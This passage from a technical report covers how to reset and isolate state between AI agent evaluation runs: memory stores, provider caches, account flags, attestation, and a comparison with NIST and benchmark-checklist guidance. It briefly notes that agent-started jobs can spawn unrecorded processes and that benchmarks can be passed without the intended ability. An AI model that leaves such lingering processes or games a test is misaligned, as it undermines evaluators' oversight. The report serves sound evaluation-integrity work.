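| Analysis disposition | Unresolved |

The evaluator updates the entry after every attempt to observe, cancel or isolate the job. The status and the analysis have separate fields because analysing runs 37 and 38 as one unit, for example, does not stop the job.

Software that wraps the agent's tools can fill in much of the record automatically. The agent can add entries too, but an empty report is poor evidence that nothing remains, because a program the agent started may have launched another without the agent detecting it. System logs are a better check, but they miss effects on machines that the evaluator doesn't monitor.

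### A coding agent with a memory store and a hosted model

Suppose an evaluator wants to test a coding agent from a fresh start. The agent stores its memory in a database and installs packages from an internal repository. The only other internet traffic is the harness's requests to a commercial provider's model. The table applies the protocol to this case.

| Component | Reset action | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
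|---|---|---|---|
| Code and files | Build a new container from the known image | Hashes match; no marker found | The image may have contained a hint from the start |
| Processes and remote builds | Stop the processes; cancel the builds and wait for confirmation | Empty process list; final status from the build service | A job may have started another that nobody recorded |
| Memory store | Create a new database in the declared starting state | Hash and number of records; no marker found | Another service may hold a copy |
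| Package repository | Give each run its own copy | A marker written in one copy is absent from the next | The copies may still fetch packages through a shared service |
| Accounts and credentials | Issue new ones and cancel the old ones | The service rejects an old key | Sessions opened with the old key may still be active |
| Conversation state at the provider | Start a new conversation without identifiers from earlier ones | The log of requests | The evaluator can't see what the provider has kept |
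| Provider's caches | Turn off response caching and separate the KV caches, where the provider allows it | Reported cache hits; response times | Neither measure reveals every cache |
| Account flags and limits | Ask the provider to clear them | The provider's reply; a log of errors and refusals | Hidden counts may remain |
| Hosted model | Request a dated version | The version name in each response; the same test questions before and after | The serving software or routing may have changed |

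The evaluator can mostly verify the first five components, but depends on the provider for the other four. An accurate certificate would therefore say that the runs were isolated on the evaluator's own systems, and that separation at the provider is unverified. Such a certificate would be enough for many coding tests, since a correctly working KV cache can't give the agent a bug fix. It would be weaker support for a test of harmful requests, where an account flag could change the result directly.

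Asking the provider to reset one known account is a better way to deal with account flags than opening a new account for every run. The provider may treat new accounts differently, or mistake the evaluator for someone trying to avoid its limits.

### What only the provider can confirm

An outside evaluator working alone cannot certify the last four rows. The network recommends comparing the results of a small exploratory test with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This comparison should catch a badly degraded model but would probably miss a fault that affects one request in a hundred.

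Provider attestation could supply some of the missing evidence. This would be a signed statement from the provider about the servers and the account during the test. No source discussed here sets out what it should contain, so the following list is synthesis:

- the version of the weights and serving software that answered, with the time of any change
- the cache settings, and whether any stored answer or summary could pass between runs
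- the account's flags, limits and request counts at the start of each run
- any staged rollout, experiment or fallback model that affected the account.

With this statement, an evaluator who saw a score drop halfway through a test could tell whether the provider had changed something. The provider would also be answerable for a specific claim. A signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true. To check its truth, an independent auditor could compare a random sample of requests with the provider's logs, but few evaluators have the access this would require.

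Evaluators can avoid most of these doubts by running an open-weight model on their own machines. They are then responsible for the serving software, and the network warns that accidentally degraded models are a particular risk for evaluators who self-host, but they can inspect the software and hash the weights.

Attestation doesn't help with the live web, because no provider controls what other people publish. An evaluator who needs a certificate of isolation has to use a frozen copy of the web or exclude the web from the claim.

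### How current guidance compares

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a draft, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment in January 2026. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers language models and agent systems in three parts: defining clear objectives and selecting benchmarks that meet them, running the evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. The protocol's first step fits the first part. In a comment on the draft, Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability an objective in its own right. Doing so would increase the need for separate runs, because carryover distorts reliability scores.

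The network's guidance is strongest on step 3. It also warns that providers of hosted models may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. But it excludes agent evaluations and refers readers to other sources, including NIST's draft and Zhu and colleagues, for the configuration of test environments.

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist is the closest of these documents to a reset protocol. Its items include clearing old state, keeping agents away from the correct answers and freezing the environment when the benchmark is released. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had tasks an agent could pass without the intended ability or fail despite having it. But each item earns one point or none, so a benchmark that only deletes its files could get the same point as one that rebuilds everything and verifies the result.

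*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluation reports state whether the evaluators tested a model or the software around it, what access they had and whether safeguards were on. It also asks for obsolescence criteria, meaning changes that would make the result out of date, such as new system components. It scores 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, which averaged 0.35 out of 2 for access and resources, compared with 1.25 for what the evaluation covered. Those reports are now old, and the scores measure openness rather than the quality of the tests. The low score for access is still a problem for a reset certificate, because readers need to know which systems the evaluator could inspect. An audit card would be a sensible place to summarize the open-effects record.

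### Testing an assistant that is supposed to remember

Developers of persistent assistants can object that a stateless test misrepresents their product, because customers use the assistant for months and pay partly for its ability to remember them.

The declared starting state can be a snapshot taken after three months' use, as in the frozen-memory tests described earlier, so that the assistant remembers its user but not the previous test question. The objection still holds for tests that start with an empty memory.

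If the claim is about how the assistant changes over time, restoring the snapshot before every question would erase those changes. The evaluator instead resets only between series of questions, and each series has to count as one unit, like the grouped runs in the delayed-write experiment.

For example, *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) tested whether agents keep to an assigned identity, including a name, a mission and a set of values. The researchers ran each of 16 invented identities on three models and started each of the 48 runs with its own new storage directory. Within a run, the agent answered 32 test prompts in separate conversations that shared the stored identity. An authorised change to the agent's mission therefore carried over to later prompts, but earlier dialogue did not. The researchers also fixed the versions of their code and kept the expected answers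 in a separate process that the agents could not read.

The study produced 1,536 answers, but the 32 answers within a run are not independent trials, because they share stored state. Zhao and Zhao therefore calculated uncertainty by resampling matched identity pairs and prompt families, and warn that even these intervals may be unreliable with so few pairs. The prompts were also always in the same order, so an effect of a prompt's position could be mistaken for an effect of memory. In a follow-up that didn't need continuity, they restored the initial state before every answer.

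This approach makes persistent assistants difficult to test, because ten simulated users with 100 interactions each give 1,000 answers but only ten units. If none of the ten series contains a serious privacy leak, the exact formula behind the 3/n rule still gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of such series with a leak. An evaluator with a fixed budget may learn more about rare failures from more users with shorter histories, if some histories are long enough for the failures to develop.
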